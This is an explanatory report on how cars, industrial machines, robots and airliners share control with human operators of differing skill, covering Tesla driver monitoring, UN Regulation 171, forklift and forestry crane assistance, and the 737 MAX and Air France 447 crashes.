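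*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how drivers respond to lockouts. The researchers lent Teslas for a month to 14 people who had never used automation like Autopilot. The cars checked for attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. The car first flashed a message. If the driver did not respond, it then made sounds, and finally it slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip. Over 1,233 trips with Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders and 16 lockouts.

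Over the month, the drivers responded faster and had fewer lockouts. But they also looked away from the road more, did more things unrelated to driving and triggered more first warnings. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. The study had no comparison group without lockouts, so it cannot show how much of the improvement the lockouts caused. It does show that drivers adapt to what the car measures, in this case a hand on the wheel.

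Newer Teslas also use a camera to monitor the driver, so nudging the wheel is less likely to satisfy the system. But Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked the road safety regulator whether Tesla's monitoring works. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from those 43 cases without knowing how many drivers stayed awake.

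Outside the United States, many countries follow UN Regulation 171, which covers cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. The original 2024 text, available from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these latest times for a driver who looks away and does not respond:

- **5 seconds:** the car tells the driver to look at the road.
- **8 seconds:** the warning becomes stronger, with a sound or vibration.
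- **13 seconds:** the car tells the driver to take control.
- **18 seconds:** the car starts to bring itself to a safe stop.

At 120 km/h, a car travels 600 metres in 18 seconds. The manufacturer must disable the system for the rest of the trip no later than the second of these emergency responses triggered by inattention. Autopilot in the American study was stricter and locked drivers out after the first.

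Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argued before the vote on the rule that five seconds was too long. He cited research finding that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Still, the regulation was a clear improvement on the previous rule, which required the car to check only for hands on the wheel and let a driver take them off for a minute.

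The regulation also forbids the car to start a manoeuvre such as a lane change while it is warning an inattentive driver. In *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, Tesla asks for an exemption from this restriction. It argues that inattention is rare, because only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a warning from its monitoring system. But that is still about 13 million lane changes. A better argument for the exemption might be that a car whose lane is about to end should not have to wait for its driver to look up.

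Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day. The comparison also does not separate drivers who supervise FSD well from those who supervise it badly, so it cannot show who should have access. EU countries may vote on approving the system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

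UN members adopted amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal combined stricter driver monitoring with permission for the car to do more on its own, including starting manoeuvres away from motorways. During the negotiations, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new permissions would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

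### Switches and speed limiters

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. American rules allow manufacturers to fit a switch that turns it off, which can help a driver get out of deep snow or drive on a racetrack. With a few exceptions for off-road settings, the system must come back on the next time the car starts. This is adaptable automation, because the driver decides when to turn it off. A beginner can press the switch as easily as a racing driver, but the reset limits a bad choice to one trip.

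Charles Farmer of the IIHS estimated in 2010 that stability control roughly halved a car's risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. That is a strong reason to have it on by default, although it does not show how many crashes are prevented by switching it back on automatically at each start. Regulation 171 instead requires assisted driving to be off whenever the car starts, whatever the driver chose last time. In both cases, drivers who want the riskier setting have to choose it again on every trip.

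Some speed limiters apply only to particular drivers, chosen by their role or record. Ford's MyKey, for example, lets parents programme a key that caps the car's top speed. The cap applies to anyone who uses that key, so a teenager can avoid it by borrowing a parent's key, and an experienced driver who picks up the teenager's key is limited too. Good evidence that such keys prevent crashes is hard to find.

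A court can make the decision for convicted drivers. Since July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order some dangerous drivers to use a limiter that keeps their car to the speed limit, instead of suspending their licence. In a Dutch trial with serious speeding offenders, published by van der Pas and colleagues in 2014, a limiter reduced speeding while it was active, but the drivers returned to their old habits after it was switched off. This suggests that a limiter can protect other people without making its user a better driver. Ordering one also doesn't require an estimate of the driver's skill, since people who speed may control a car very well.

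### Does experience improve takeovers?

Skill matters most when the automation reaches its limits and the driver has to take over. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Highly automated driving*, using a simulator and 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, all licensed for at least two years. The car drove itself at 110 km/h while the driver read a text on a side screen. After about six minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. The driver had eight seconds to brake or move into the next lane, where two faster cars were approaching from behind. Drivers succeeded if they avoided colliding with any of these cars.

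Drivers who covered more miles a year were more likely to succeed, but age and years since getting a licence did not predict the result. A good memory for locations and skill at following a moving target by hand also helped. People who were better at suppressing impulses crashed more often, possibly because they concentrated harder on reading.

The best statistical model classified about 71% of drivers correctly. In an earlier study of nearly the same situation, 59% of drivers crashed. If the proportion was similar here, predicting a crash for every driver would have been right about 59% of the time, so 71% is a modest improvement. The model would be a poor basis for refusing anyone access to automation.

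In the earlier research that Schnebelen and colleagues review, experienced drivers consistently took over better than novices, but not faster. In one study of training, people who had practised takeovers regained control sooner than those who had only read instructions or followed a tutorial. Practice did not improve where they looked, and the study did not measure how well they then drove. A separate analysis of many experiments found better takeovers after training. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) reports that people with less experience of automation take longer to respond.

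How quickly a driver takes over can depend more on the situation than on the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. A driver's response time on a quiet motorway may therefore be a poor guide to their response time in heavy traffic.

Drivers may also pay less attention as they gain experience. Mütze cites a study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used assisted driving. Drivers with the most practice at taking over may therefore be less likely than others to be watching the road when they have to take over.

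### Attention without ability

Cars monitor signs of attention, such as gaze and hands on the wheel, but rarely measure whether an attentive driver could handle an emergency. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must allow for drivers' reaction times when they design the system, which means designing for an assumed driver. The regulation does not require the car to check whether the actual driver reacts that quickly.

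Tesla has advertised FSD with a 93-year-old customer who uses it to visit her family. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes lawyers who object that slow reactions, poor eyesight or memory problems make someone a bad backup for the software. Such a driver could watch the road, never trigger a lockout and still respond too late. But taking FSD away might not make the driver safer, because they may then drive the whole way by hand. The right comparison is between that person's driving with and without the software, and neither the Safety Score nor a lockout is based on it.

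A car could measure a driver's supervision more directly by recording how quickly and smoothly the driver responds to planned handovers. But an easy handover on an empty road might reveal little, and creating a difficult one in traffic would be dangerous. A simulator could present emergencies safely, but like a pilot's check flight, it would show only what people can do when prepared.

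## How do industrial sites tie machine control to skill?

Most industrial sites match control to a person's role rather than their skill. Matching it to skill should be easier for an industrial employer than for a carmaker, because the employer has usually trained its operators and can watch them work, while the carmaker has to judge drivers it has never met.

### Control rooms

In a chemical works or a power station, a user's account determines what that person can change. A viewer can only read the screens. An operator can start and stop equipment, acknowledge alarms and change setpoints (target temperatures, pressures or flows), often only within a fixed range. A supervisor may be able to go outside that range, and an engineer can change the range itself, the alarm limits and the control program.

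These permissions depend more on a person's job responsibilities than on skill. An operator with thirty years on the same unit may not be able to change an alarm limit that a newly hired engineer can change. This is partly to prevent a tired operator from silencing an annoying alarm without telling anyone. Outside nuclear power, where regulators license individual operators, the employer usually decides who gets which account. Many plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down at a dangerous pressure, regardless of who is logged in.

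Role-based accounts exist mainly for security and accountability. Good evidence on whether they prevent operating mistakes is hard to find.

### Forklifts

Forklift settings come closer to following skill. A Yale manual describes a truck on which a supervisor gives each driver a password and chooses which of four performance modes is the highest that driver may use. The last column below assumes that the truck brakes equally hard in every mode, so braking distance is proportional to the square of speed.

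| Mode | Top speed | Acceleration | Braking distance from top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 64% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Drivers can choose any mode up to the maximum their supervisor has set for them, but only when the truck is standing still. The truck checks only the driver's password, not their skill, so a trainee may still be in mode 1 after a year of practice if the supervisor never revisits the settings.

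Other manufacturers offer similar controls for different purposes. Toyota Forklifts' *Tuning forklifts for optimal performance* describes trucks with more than 60 adjustable settings, including speed and acceleration, which a site can protect with passwords. Caterpillar promotes its excavator profiles as a convenient way to restore each operator's preferred settings when several people share a machine.

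Drivers still need judgement when a truck's top speed is lowered. The sideways force on a turning truck rises with the square of its speed and falls as the turn gets wider. A truck at full speed in mode 1 therefore experiences as much sideways force as one at full speed in mode 4 if its turn is about a third as wide. *Operating the Forklift*, guidance from the American workplace safety agency OSHA, cites a rule that drivers must slow to a safe speed when turning, which leaves the driver to decide what speed is safe.

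No independent trial of forklift profiles seems to exist. The closest evidence concerns telematics, devices that record how people drive company vehicles. TRL's *Assisting the update of INDG382 Vehicle technologies*, a British review, found six studies from the previous ten years, which generally reported less speeding, swerving and harsh braking. Only one of them examined collisions, and the only properly controlled trial to examine collisions was published in 2000. There are physical reasons to drive forklifts more slowly, but they don't show that a separate limit for each driver works better than one limit for everyone.

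### Excavators, graders and cranes

Excavator operators generally need five to ten years to reach expert level, according to *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024). Manufacturers have responded with machines that do part of the steering.

Hashimoto and Fujino (2019), in *Comparative Study of Experienced and Inexperienced Operators with Auto-controlled Construction Machine*, tested a motor grader, a vehicle with a long blade, at a Japanese public research institute. Ten operators used it to level the stone base of a 65-metre road, once under manual control and once with a system that tracked the machine's position and moved the blade to match the planned surface. The six less experienced operators averaged 102 minutes manually and 64 with the system. The four with at least 15 years of experience averaged 57 and 51 minutes, which Hashimoto and Fujino considered almost the same.

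Surface accuracy also improved more for the less experienced operators. Their typical deviation from the planned height fell from 28 to 14 mm, while the veterans' fell from 13 to 10 mm. With the system, the less experienced operators worked about as accurately as the veterans did by hand, though more slowly. Two of them also wore eye trackers in both conditions. When working by hand, they watched the area near the blade 90% of the time. With the system, this fell to 51% for one and 70% for the other, which left more time to look ahead.

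A study by Trimble, which sells such systems, found a large benefit for experts too. The company's public relations manager described the results in Global Construction Review's *Can machine-guided equipment ease the skills shortage?* Sixteen operators dug a 15-metre trench with an excavator. Novices were 62% faster with automatic control of the boom and bucket than without it, and the experts' average time fell from 9 minutes 56 seconds to 5 minutes 25 seconds. But everyone dug first with manual control alone, then with guidance on a screen, and last with automatic control, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The benefit to experts may also differ between digging a trench and working on a road surface.

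Forestry cranes for handling logs have several joints, and the operator normally controls each one separately. With boom-tip control, the operator steers the end of the crane and a computer works out how to move the joints.

Boom-tip control saves beginners a lot of time on forwarders, which pick up logs and carry them to the road. *The effect of boom-tip control on harvester time consumption* (Manner and Lundström, 2025) cites an experiment in which students spent 25% to 30% less time on crane work with it. Manner, Mörk and Englund followed seven experienced forwarder operators through 1,238 loads of ordinary work. Loading and unloading took 5.8% less time with boom-tip control, which shortened the whole job by about 4%.

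The gap between beginners and veterans looks smaller on harvesters, which fell trees and cut them up. In Manner, Mörnberg and Ersson (2025), *Boom-tip control reduces novice operators’ time consumption for crane work with harvesters*, 18 students with at most four weeks of experience had to grip 13 standing trees in turn without touching any others. They averaged 232 seconds without boom-tip control and 210 with it. Students with an extra week of experience were also about 22 seconds faster, so the assistance was worth roughly a week of practice.

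Manner and Lundström tested the assistance with two experienced operators in real forests. It reduced the time per cubic metre of wood by 10% for a man with 40 years of experience and made no difference for a colleague with 15. Both had used it for months before the trial and had to switch it off for the first half. Some of the 10% reduction may therefore reflect trouble readjusting to the old controls.

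In one experiment, experienced operators performed worse with boom-tip control. Zemánek and Fiľo (2022), in *Influence of Intelligent Boom Control in Forwarders on Performance of Operators*, had two beginners and two people with four to five years of crane experience use a forwarder simulator for four days each, alternating between working with and without boom-tip control. With it, the beginners' errors, such as hitting the cab with a log, fell from 6.4 to 3.3 per 20-minute session. The experienced operators' errors rose from 0.8 to 1.2, and the number of logs moved fell from 98 to 89. The log counts seem to come from only one experienced operator, because a technical fault lost the other's data.

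Zemánek and Fiľo attribute the veterans' lost performance to old habits, which fits the Swedish results. Those veterans had only two days with the assistance, while the two Swedish harvester operators had months to get used to it and neither lost time. A site that switched the assistance off for its experts after a bad first week might therefore keep them from a later gain. Manner, Mörnberg and Ersson recommend fitting it to all new forest machines, regardless of who will drive them.

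The assistance creates a problem for beginners who later have to work without it. In an experiment by Skogforsk (2018), the Swedish forestry research institute, students who learned with boom-tip control worked faster and felt less strain than those who learned with conventional control. After a term, the two groups swapped. Switching to boom-tip control seemed to cause no trouble, but giving it up was harder. A company with both old and new machines would be wise to train people on both.

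### Remote robots

Experts can also differ from one another, as Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020) showed in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*. They recruited six bomb disposal experts and six people who had controlled robots for MIT in a disaster-response competition. All twelve directed a two-armed robot that they could see only on screens.

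In one arrangement, the operators showed the robot where to put its hands by moving a virtual copy of them, and the robot planned the movement. The bomb-disposal group took significantly longer than the competition group, who had used the software before. In another, the robot suggested each movement and waited for approval, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. The groups' times then no longer differed significantly, and the robot had fewer unintended collisions with the target object than with any other method tested. Twelve people are too few to show that the groups had become equal. The robot had also learned the tasks beforehand, so its suggestions might be much less useful in an unfamiliar situation.

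The rope experiment had a similar result. Without help, novices averaged 121 seconds on successful attempts and experienced operators averaged 109. With the gentler controller, both groups averaged about 96 seconds, though the experienced group's improvement was not statistically significant.

When a robot works alone for long periods, its operator's task becomes deciding when to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied how people do this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (January 2026). Twenty-seven staff and doctoral students from an Australian research agency and Monash University watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new place to go. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot getting into difficulty, and the researchers then simulated what would have happened after each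 intervention.

The researchers in this study measured expertise as experience, sorting participants by their self-reported familiarity with AI, robotics and similar simulations into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. The novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, often as soon as the robot stalled, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover. Experienced operators also tended to point the robot away from the obstacle. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage where it had trouble.

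The robot explored about as much after novices intervened as it did with no human help, and significantly more after the other groups intervened. In one of the four tunnels, however, it did better alone, because it got into difficulty only near the end and few people noticed the mistake.

The novices didn't seem to know that their interventions helped so little. They rated their confidence at 7.0 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.8 for the experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediates. A machine that assigned authority based on confidence would have given novices about as much as experienced operators and given intermediates the least, although the intermediates' interventions were useful.

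These results are tentative. The study included only five experienced operators, and eight of the 27 participants gave no confidence ratings. The timing analysis also seems to have treated each person's four attempts as if they came from four different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate expertise from behaviour during the work and adjust their autonomy to match. Timing alone would be a risky basis for this, because an expert who spots a real danger early would look like a novice. Having the robot ask for help may be a simpler improvement. Most participants wanted it to say when it needed help, and this preference didn't depend significantly on their expertise.

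### Why sites use roles instead of measured skill

Factories still make little use of machines that change their share of the work, according to Bernabei and Costantino (2023) in *Design a dynamic automation system to adaptively allocate functions*. Their own design framework had not yet been tested in a factory. Nobody seems to have surveyed manufacturers about the reasons, so it is uncertain how much each obstacle below matters.

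A skill estimate has to belong to a particular person, but workers often share logins. A control-room account may stay open from one shift to the next because having to log in during an emergency can be dangerous. The American standards agency NIST warned in its *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (2015) that operators under stress may forget or mistype a password and be locked out when they are most needed. However, a program that monitored a shared account would estimate the crew's average skill instead of each operator's.

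Shared access also makes mistakes hard to trace. In 2021, someone at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setpoint for lye from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator quickly reversed the change. The plant's computers shared a password for remote access. Officials first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. A hard limit on the setpoint for every account would have blocked the change, whether a hacker or an employee made it.

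Workers have reason to distrust a machine that scores them. A patent text published by the European Patent Office describes warehouse systems in which a central computer monitors vehicle operators' performance, and it presents higher productivity as vital to cutting costs. An employer could use the same data to set a driver's safe speed and to decide whom to dismiss. Drivers paid by the pallet could also lose money if their speed is set low.

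Labour law and agreements can therefore delay or block such systems. In Germany, an employer needs the consent of the works council, which represents employees, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The EU's AI Act also classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk and imposes extra duties on it. A role is easier to negotiate because workers can see who assigned it and challenge the decision.

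The last obstacle is the difficulty of showing that a machine is safe when its behaviour varies from person to person. A loader with three kinds of help, each with four possible strengths, has 64 combinations, and the manufacturer also has to consider what happens when the machine switches between them. If the strengths vary continuously, nobody can test every combination, so the manufacturer has to prove that the machine stays within safe limits whatever the skill estimate is.

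A manufacturer can test a forklift at its highest speed and acceleration, and the truck should then be at least as easy to stop in its lower modes. A machine that shares the steering with its operator has no obvious worst case to test, since too much help may be dangerous for one operator and too little for another.

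## What happened when aircraft designers assumed too much of pilots?

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after their crews did not respond to a fault as Boeing had assumed. Manufacturers have to predict how pilots will respond to serious failures before an airliner carries passengers, and a prediction that is too optimistic puts every crew that flies the aircraft at risk.

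### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engines tend to push the nose up, which brings the aircraft closer to a stall (a loss of lift). Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots tilt the same surface to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

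*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, explains that the original MCAS design relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. MCAS pushed the nose down only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, when that sensor's reading exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

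To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which also disabled their own electric trim. They then had to adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Pilots did not know about MCAS or its limits, and FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware* notes that neither the crew's manuals nor their training covered the system.

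### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers sort possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A more severe class brings stricter safety requirements. Boeing put unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight in the "major" class, on the basis of four assumptions that it used for all its aircraft:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
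- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The designers therefore assumed an ordinary pilot who would quickly understand what was wrong.

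Boeing checked the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The tests allowed for slow reactions. According to KNKT, the movement had gone past its limit before the pilots responded, and they could still recover with the column alone.

However, the tests left out the cause of the movement, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so Boeing's test pilots did not experience its other effects. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree, which triggers more alerts. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that the tests also omitted repeated activations.

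*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, describes a similar weakness in official guidance on response times. FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow at least one second to recognise certain faults and one to three seconds to react. An international review of the MAX's certification found that manufacturers seemed to take this to mean that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

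The international review found no studies that supported those times. In FAA experiments, private pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance suggested, even when they expected the event. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one.

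### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. When the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed nose-up and called for the flaps to be extended again. This kept MCAS from acting, though the pilots could not have known why the nose-down trim had stopped. Less than three minutes later, the flaps were retracted again and MCAS resumed.

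The pilots were busy with another effect of the same broken sensor. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took 72 seconds to find it and start reading, at one point saying it did not exist. Meanwhile, air traffic controllers kept giving them new headings. The crew never used the cutout switches.

MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain usually trimmed the nose back up for about as long as MCAS had acted, or longer, and kept the aircraft under control. He then asked the first officer, who had been handling the checklist and most of the radio calls, to take over. In the last minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed back for only about 10. Near the end he was pulling the column with 93 pounds of force. Certification rules allow a design to require at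 most 75 pounds from a pilot using both hands, and only briefly. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

The captain had 6,028 flying hours and the first officer 5,174, mostly on 737s, so hours alone would not have identified this crew as weak. The first officer's training records were more informative, showing that he had failed a check in 2013 and that instructors had noted his tendency to fixate on one thing and his trouble recovering from stalls. But those remarks were four or five years old, he had since passed his checks, and nobody can be sure that a pilot with a cleaner record would have saved the aircraft.

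### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to repeated nose-down trim. Ethiopian Airlines had added these instructions to its manuals by 10 March 2019, when flight 302 left Addis Ababa. The captain had 8,122 flight hours and generally above-average training results, and the first officer had 361 flight hours. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one.

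*B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the investigation by the aviation safety library SKYbrary, gives the stabiliser's position in trim units, where a lower number means more nose-down. MCAS first moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1. The captain partly reversed this, but a second activation moved it to 0.4. He trimmed back to 2.3, and the crew then apparently flipped the cutout switches, as the new instructions required.

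This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim. The engines were still at take-off power, and the speed rose past the 340-knot limit. The investigators judged that turning the stabiliser by hand would have taken too much force and time. For about two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling on their columns.

The pilots then seem to have switched the electric trim back on, because the flight recorder shows two very short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

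### Could the crews have recovered?

Some experts argued that competent pilots could have survived the fault by following existing procedures. In Fortune (2018), the safety consultant John Cox asked why the Lion Air pilots had not shut off the trim motor, a remedy pilots had learned for decades. According to Arab News, Boeing pointed out that the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had done so.

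Two official bodies later made a similar argument about Ethiopian 302. The NTSB said in 2022 that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. It named the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of engine power as a cause of the crash, alongside MCAS. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, also criticised the captain's insistence on engaging the autopilot while the stick shaker was active.

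Three crews faced the fault on the flights that the NTSB examined, and only one landed safely.

| Flight | Pilots in the cockpit | Cutout switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Two, plus a third in a spare seat | Used after several nose-down movements | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Two | Not used | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Two | Used after the second movement, then apparently reversed | Crashed |

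The first flight shows that a crew could survive the fault with the procedures it had. But Boeing had not assumed that a third pilot would be present, and according to The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019), he diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. He had no controls to handle, so he was free to watch. Even with his help, the captain turned the trim motor back on once, saw the problem return and switched it off again.

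The Ethiopian flight is harder to judge. The pilots made serious mistakes, especially leaving the engines at take-off power. But they had read the new instructions and flipped the right switches within minutes of take-off, so knowing about the cutout procedure was not enough. They also had to trim the aircraft fully before using the switches and control its speed while the stick shaker rattled.

Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would cope, but they cast doubt on a very high success rate. If 99% of crews could handle the fault, the chance that at least two out of three would fail is about 1 in 3,400. If 90% could, it is about 1 in 36. The calculation treats the flights as independent, although the pilots on both Lion Air flights were missing the same information.

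The critics are probably right that better flying could have saved both aircraft. That does not make the design acceptable, because an airline has to carry passengers with the pilots it has. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once, and in 2022 it also faulted the Ethiopian crew.

### What changed after the crashes

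The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It said that Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure might trigger, and that other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners. It wanted the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It also wanted the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems.

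None of the seven specified who should fly the tests. In January 2020, a special committee on the FAA's certification process called for tests with several simultaneous failures and with pilots like those who would eventually fly the aircraft. The FAA (2022) responded to the committee's advice on pilot error and expected crew skills by promising to evaluate its existing rules and industry standards.

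Congress went further in December 2020, when it passed a law telling the FAA to make manufacturers include airline pilots "of varying levels of experience" in their operational evaluations of new airliners. Godlewski reports in *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* that the FAA now includes such pilots, from American and foreign airlines, on the boards that evaluate training for new types. Their participation should improve training, but it does not by itself test the assumptions behind a design.

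Other parts of the law have conditions. *Pilot training requirements*, a section of the U.S. Code, will require manufacturers to base their designs on realistic pilot response times, supported by test data or other validated methods, but only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review. New airliners must also have an alerting system that helps pilots set priorities, but designs submitted before the law passed are exempt. Newly built MAX aircraft need approved safety improvements starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and those already in service need them within three years of that certification.

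A separate FAA rule (2024) made the requirements for safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent. There is still little guidance on choosing test pilots, according to GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). The association's voluntary guidelines recommend three to five crews for certification tests, including some pilots with roughly the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000.

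Such small tests can easily miss a serious problem. If one crew in ten could not handle a fault, a test with five crews would have a 59% chance of missing it, and a test with three crews would have a 73% chance. GAMA also recommends training the test pilots well enough to rule out lack of training as a cause of their errors. This helps engineers isolate flaws in the design, but the results will be too optimistic if airlines train their pilots less thoroughly.

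Tests also need protection from influence by the company that makes the product. A 2020 Senate Commerce Committee report found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the MAX was awaiting approval to fly again.

Since the MAX returned to service, MCAS has compared readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, and it does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. With these limits, a crew that is slow to identify the fault is in much less danger.

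### Air France 447

Unlike MCAS, which kept acting against its pilots, the automation on Air France flight 447 suddenly handed control to the crew. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. The BEA's 2012 final report reconstructs what followed.

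Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine power. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the protection that normally stops an Airbus pilot from stalling the aircraft. The co-pilots therefore had to fly by hand just as they lost reliable speed readings and the protection that might have corrected a mistake.

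The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and the crew could have managed at first by keeping the nose angle and engine power close to what they had been. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

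A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

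The co-pilot who was flying had 2,936 hours of flight time, the other co-pilot 6,547 and the captain almost 11,000. But the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where thin air makes handling more delicate, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Airliners almost always cruise on autopilot, so thousands of hours in the cockpit had given the co-pilots very little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

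The instruments did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. The NTSB's 2019 report, which compares the accident with the two MAX crashes, cites the BEA's finding that a series of failure messages did not lead the crew to the blocked probes or the right procedure. The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for such cases. Investigators closed that recommendation in 2019 after rating the response "partially adequate".

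Other crews had lost airspeed readings in similar conditions and continued safely, so the failure did not make a crash inevitable. But the BEA criticised the wider assumption in aviation safety that a surprised crew will first keep control of the aircraft and then quickly identify the right procedure. If the pilots don't understand what is happening, both steps can fail together.

Pilot training has since focused more on these skills. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires US airlines to train pilots in manual handling and in recovery from stalls and other loss of control. The rule was mainly a response to another 2009 crash, that of a Colgan Air commuter aircraft in New York State.

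### A skill estimate that nobody could revise in flight

Boeing assessed the danger of an MCAS fault in 2012 and again in 2016, and Airbus certified the A330 in the early 1990s. Both designs relied on assumptions about the skill of pilots in general, made years before the flights. Nothing on board could revise those assumptions when a particular crew became confused.

MCAS kept acting after the pilots had repeatedly opposed it, while the A330 returned control to pilots who were not ready for it. Giving pilots more authority would have helped with MCAS but might have done nothing on the A330.

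A live estimate of skill might not have helped much either. The Ethiopian captain had above-average training results, and a program that assessed him on routine flights would probably have rated him highly. Surprise and conflicting alarms exposed the weaknesses on all three flights, and by then a program would have had only minutes to detect them.

MCAS could have responded to simpler evidence. On Lion Air 610, the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by 20 degrees throughout the flight, and the captain repeatedly trimmed against the software. Either fact was a good reason for MCAS to stop, however skilled the pilots were. The A330's problem was harder to solve because its computers had lost the speed data they needed to fly safely. Its crew needed clearer instruments and practice flying by hand during cruise.

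## What happens when a machine overrules or delays an expert?

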